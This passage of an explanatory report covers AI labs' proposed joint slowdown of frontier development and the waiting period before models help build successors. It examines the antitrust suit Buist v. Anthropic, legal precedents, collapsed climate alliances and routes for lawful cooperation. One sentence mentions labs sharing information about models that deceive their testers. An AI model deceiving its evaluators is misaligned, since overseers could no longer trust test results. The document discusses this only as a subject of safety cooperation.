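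Anthropic's delays are better documented because Amodei announced them himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had voluntarily begun to follow some of the rules he wanted Congress to pass. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes two of the steps. One is a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. The other is an experiment with a 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new model to help develop later ones.

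Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and used its model to estimate the effects of both steps. He estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure was slightly too low. The effect is presumably this small mostly because Anthropic's research continued during the delay. He estimated that a 14-day waiting period, if the company kept it up from then on, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

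Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. In Lifland's model, that wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Under both waits, full automation of AI research slips by roughly the length of the wait. That makes sense if researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so that each new model's help arrives later. The figures are medians of wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a real rule would probably cause a shorter delay.

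Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the research group Epoch AI gave it a record 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. At the previous rate of about 14 points a year, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months, but this one took about two. Two models are too few to show a trend, and the companies had presumably built much of both before September. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast", but his promise is difficult to test because nobody outside the companies knows how fast the models would have improved without it.

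### The second essay and its critics

Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or bodies they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The waiting period would limit how fast AI could improve itself. The government could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he said that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

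That last point answers Sacks, since Amodei would keep liability and add regulation to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability was vital but not enough on its own. Amodei's position also counts against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted a convenient federal law would normally ask for it to override stricter state laws and shield the company from lawsuits, and he asked for neither. Mowshowitz was less impressed by Anthropic's claim to be leading a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safer practices. Amodei concedes that this strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, so Anthropic must also race.

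Lifland objected that the plan depends on a short slowdown. Amodei had written in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause research at once to show Beijing that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

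They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would hold back models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's method requires judging each model's safety, and Lifland expects those judgements to be disputed because the science is young. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily, but a cap would slow useful research as well as dangerous research.

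Others in the industry never accepted the case for a slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the four heads' support for one a rare moment of agreement among the big labs, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had spent the summer attacking his rivals' pessimism, was not among the four. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts.

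Politicians who have tried to pass safety laws have another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. When he ran for Congress, a political fund called Leading the Future made him its first target. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the fund's large donors. A donation by one executive is not company policy, but OpenAI itself opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a year after its chief executive signed the statement on extinction. A legislator in Bores's position would have good reason to wait to see the lobbying records before believing what the company heads say.

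Anthropic, which had gone furthest in September, attracted the harshest criticism in November. On the 18th the Center for AI Safety, which had gathered the 2023 signatures, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its promise to pause alone. The centre said more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

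People with such different aims are unlikely to have wanted the same thing from Anthropic, and the statement appeared while the company was preparing to sell shares, when criticism would hurt most. Executives elsewhere could conclude either that a company that warns the public will be held to its warnings, which should make the warnings more honest, or that a quieter company gets less trouble. Meta, which had neither asked for a slowdown nor promised one, faced no such statement.

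## Competition law and joint statements by rivals

Six days after the heads of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown, four of their customers sued the companies over it. An executive who warns alone may lose business to rivals. Rivals could reduce that risk by speaking together, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product is legally suspect in the United States, whatever their motive. Charles Prince cited this legal problem as one reason he asked regulators, rather than the other bank chiefs, to tighten lending in 2007.

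### When speaking together counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, bans agreements that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show that separate firms made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break this law.

Firms can agree without meeting. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their films at low prices. The distributors largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. A coordinated statement creates the same kind of common knowledge among rivals, which makes it both persuasive and legally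 risky.

Matching a rival's behavior isn't enough on its own to break competition law. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, or the judge will dismiss it before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Public remarks can meet that test. Executives at the largest US airlines spent years telling investors and conferences about their "capacity discipline", meaning they would add few seats. Passengers sued in 2015, a judge let the case go ahead, and American and Southwest later paid a combined $60 million to settle.

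A conditional commitment can cause legal trouble even if no rival accepts it. On a 2004 investor call, Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, explained how it would end a price war and said it would resume the war if its only rival didn't cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused Valassis of inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006. Anthropic's written promise to match its competitors' safety measures is similarly conditional, though it concerns safety rather than prices.

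Courts condemn some agreements outright, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts might treat an agreement to slow AI either way. It resembles a limit on output, but it would limit how good the models become rather than how many people can use them, and judges usually hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright.

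Governments have treated agreements to slow innovation as illegal before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing devices that reduce smog, and the companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Those agreements made cars more harmful to the public, while the AI companies say that theirs would make their products safer.

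That difference may help them less than one would expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, holding that Congress had already chosen competition, so firms could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The heads of the AI companies make a very similar argument when they say that the race pushes each of them to move faster than is safe.

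The engineers could lawfully have asked legislators to ban price competition among them. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, companies have been free to lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. The employees' July letter, which asked for government action, therefore carries much less antitrust risk than a private agreement with the same aim.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was filed in the federal court for Northern California on 18 September 2026. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, of agreeing to slow improvements to competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They live in Florida and California,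 according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

The complaint relies on public statements and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer, and the replies of the other company heads as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If a court accepts this reasoning, companies will have a reason not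 to ask in public whether their cooperation is legal.

The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed a day after Altman's remark that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This suggests private contact before the essay, though companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop their models. The newsletter writer Amee Vanderpool says the complaint also dates the coordination to the July letter. The letter is weaker evidence because it was a request to the government.

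The claimed harm is that subscribers get less for their money when rivals improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. The law allows damages of three times the actual loss. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, a loss most subscribers would hardly notice, each could claim $3 a month, and ten million subscribers could claim $360 million for a year.

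The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving even that dollar. None of the four company heads named a speed limit, a date or a model, and Demis Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. Altman had been discussing a slower pace inside OpenAI before Amodei published, which suggests he had his own reasons. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released models that advanced faster than the previous trend, so the subscribers would have to show that the models would have been even better without the alleged agreement. However, Amodei has since announced a six-week delay to one training run. He called it voluntary, and a company may lawfully delay its own work, but the plaintiffs could argue that Anthropic was keeping to the agreement. Anything the companies do to make their September promises more credible also makes the alleged agreement easier to prove.

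Another suit shows some of the procedural obstacles. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim from ChatGPT users who accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft failed to move the case into private arbitration. OpenAI may be more able to do so when its own subscribers sue, because its consumer terms have required arbitration for most disputes.

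If the case survives these problems, the companies will face the 1978 ruling against the engineers. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI could spin out of control and "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" governed its safety. He and the company heads seem to disagree less about the danger than about who should set the limits. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. No judge seems to have ruled on any part of the case by early December 2026.

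### How the climate alliances came apart

Banks, insurers and investors had already tried making public pledges together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the backing of the United Nations. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and each set its own interim targets. Insurers founded a similar alliance that July. Large investors joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and Climate Action 100+, which pressed the biggest polluters to cut emissions.

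Republican officials described all this as collusion. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership in the banking alliance. In May 2023, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the insurers. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed climate groups and investors, and in June 2024 published a report accusing a "climate cartel" of conspiring to force companies to cut output. Democrats on the committee replied that the legal theory was bogus and protected oil companies. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their shareholdings and joint pledges to make coal companies produce less and that this had raised the price of electricity.

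| Alliance | Prominent departures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance | Munich Re, March 2023; Axa, Allianz and Swiss Re, May 2023 | Closed in April 2024 |
| Climate Action 100+ | The asset managers of JPMorgan and State Street, and Pimco, February 2024 | Carried on without them |
| Net Zero Asset Managers | Vanguard, December 2022; BlackRock, January 2025 | Suspended its activities in January 2025 |
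| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | The six largest American banks, December 2024 to January 2025; HSBC, Barclays and UBS, summer 2025 | Closed in October 2025 |

Legal fears helped weaken the climate alliances of banks and insurers. In September 2022, before the attorneys general wrote to the banks, the Financial Times reported that several American banks were threatening to leave their alliance because strict United Nations criteria on coal might expose them to lawsuits. The campaign that wrote the criteria softened them. Munich Re left the insurers' alliance, saying that it could hardly pursue climate goals jointly without material antitrust risk and would pursue them alone. The insurers had just adopted a method for setting targets on their customers' emissions, which comes close to deciding together whom to insure.

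The American banks' departures fit a political explanation better. The banks stayed for two years after the attorneys general demanded their documents, then all six left within about a month of each other, shortly after Donald Trump's election. The legal threat had also grown, since Texas had sued the investors only days before Goldman Sachs became the first bank to leave. But a bank that feared only the legal risk of the joint pledge could have kept its own targets, and Wells Fargo dropped its main climate targets within three months of leaving. In Texas, the legal and political pressures were hard to separate, because a 2021 law barred public bodies from giving contracts to companies that boycotted the energy industry, and the state's attorney general was reviewing whether membership of the alliance counted as a boycott.

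Each departure made the remaining banks more conspicuous, a threshold cascade in reverse. In April 2025 the alliance stopped requiring members to align with a warming limit of 1.5°C, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. On 3 October the alliance announced that its members had voted to close it. No court had ruled that it broke the law. The legal threat probably did less damage than political pressure to the banks, but more to the insurers.

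But a federal judge in Texas took the theory seriously in August 2025, when he refused to dismiss most of the states' case against the three investors. He accepted that they might have coordinated through public pledges followed by similar conduct. His ruling doesn't bind a judge in California, but the *Buist* plaintiffs make a similar argument. The AI companies also face more legal risk than the banks in one respect, because each bank chose its own targets, while Amodei proposed that direct competitors share limits on how fast they improve the same kind of product.

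### The waiver and its critics

Amodei wrote that the government doesn't need to take part in the companies' talks, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No agency can grant a complete waiver. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and generally only Congress can prevent that.

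In Congress, the effort is associated with Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It seems to have been dropped in later negotiations, and no exemption appears to have become law by early December.

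A month before the speeches, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a proposed bill meant to keep competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. This may not have been the senators' text, but a provision limited to security would help a company warn its rivals about a break-in or a dangerous flaw. It probably wouldn't protect an agreement to train weaker models or release them later.

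The Trump administration rejected the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, so either the request had grown since Amodei's essay or he and the administration disagree about what counts as narrow. As with the July letter, the charge is stronger against rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow than against a simple limit on the most advanced models.

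Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible if the exemption is meant as a stopgap until a law passes. But officials would set the limits under a law, whereas an exemption might let the companies set them while everyone else waits for the law.

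Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. So people who suspect a cartel don't necessarily oppose all cooperation between the companies.

### Cooperating under existing law

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the corporate law firm Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. American law offers several routes, but they protect research and discussion much better than they protect a joint slowdown.

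| Route | What it offers | Would it cover an agreement to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter, or FTC advisory opinion | The agency says in advance whether it would object | Perhaps, but customers and states could still sue |
| Registered joint research venture | Judgement by effects, and damages equal to the actual loss | Mostly not, because the law excludes most limits on members' other research |
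| Standards body | Similar protection for the body itself | No, because the companies taking part aren't protected |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court, if the government sponsors the agreement | Possibly, if the president found it necessary for national defence |
| Joint request for a law | Broad protection for making the request | No, only the request is protected |

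The letters are the most practical of these. In July 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not object if they shared information about factories for making Covid antibody treatments. The companies could describe exactly what they would share, and had agreed not to exchange prices. AI companies could similarly describe what they would share about models that deceive their testers. They would find it harder to describe a slowdown in advance, because the right pace would depend on models that nobody has built yet.

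Antitrust specialists seem to prefer this kind of guidance to an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether a safety slowdown would need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters, but warned against an exemption because of the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber chose the panel and didn't name the respondents it quoted, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

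The respondent who asked for prompt replies thought that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another objected that it could lead officials and judges to weigh lost competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. If the second respondent is right, guidance can reassure companies that share test results or agree on how to run evaluations, but it can't legalize an agreement to slow down. Guidance also wouldn't have prevented *Buist*, which is a private suit. To limit their pace together, the companies would need a statute, or the government would have to impose the limits itself. One panel member preferred government limits, arguing that the large developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

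The European Union has gone further than the United States in allowing rivals to cooperate for the public good. Under guidelines it adopted in 2023, the European Commission is unlikely to object to a shared sustainability standard that meets six conditions. Any competitor must be free to take part, nobody may be forced to join, and members must remain free to exceed the standard. Members may share only the sensitive information they need to, and must give outsiders fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members' combined market share must be no more than 20%.

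The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include social goals and human rights, but they don't mention AI safety. The leading labs would almost certainly have more than 20% of the chatbot market between them, and a pact that made models improve more slowly would arguably reduce quality. In that case, the companies would need the general exception in EU competition law. They would have to show that the agreement brought real benefits, was no stricter than necessary, left some competition in place, and gave consumers a fair share of the benefits. The last condition might be easier to meet than it sounds, because the Commission accepts that drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. People who use chatbots would likewise benefit from avoiding an AI disaster.

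Regulators may still ask for numbers. In 2013 power companies in the Netherlands wanted to agree to close five old coal plants. The Dutch competition authority estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about €75 million a year and bring environmental benefits worth about €30 million, and it advised that the agreement would probably be illegal. An authority assessing an AI slowdown would have to put a value on a small and disputed reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and AI researchers' answers in surveys vary widely with the question asked. Even if the Commission approved a slowdown, American subscribers could sue over it in California.
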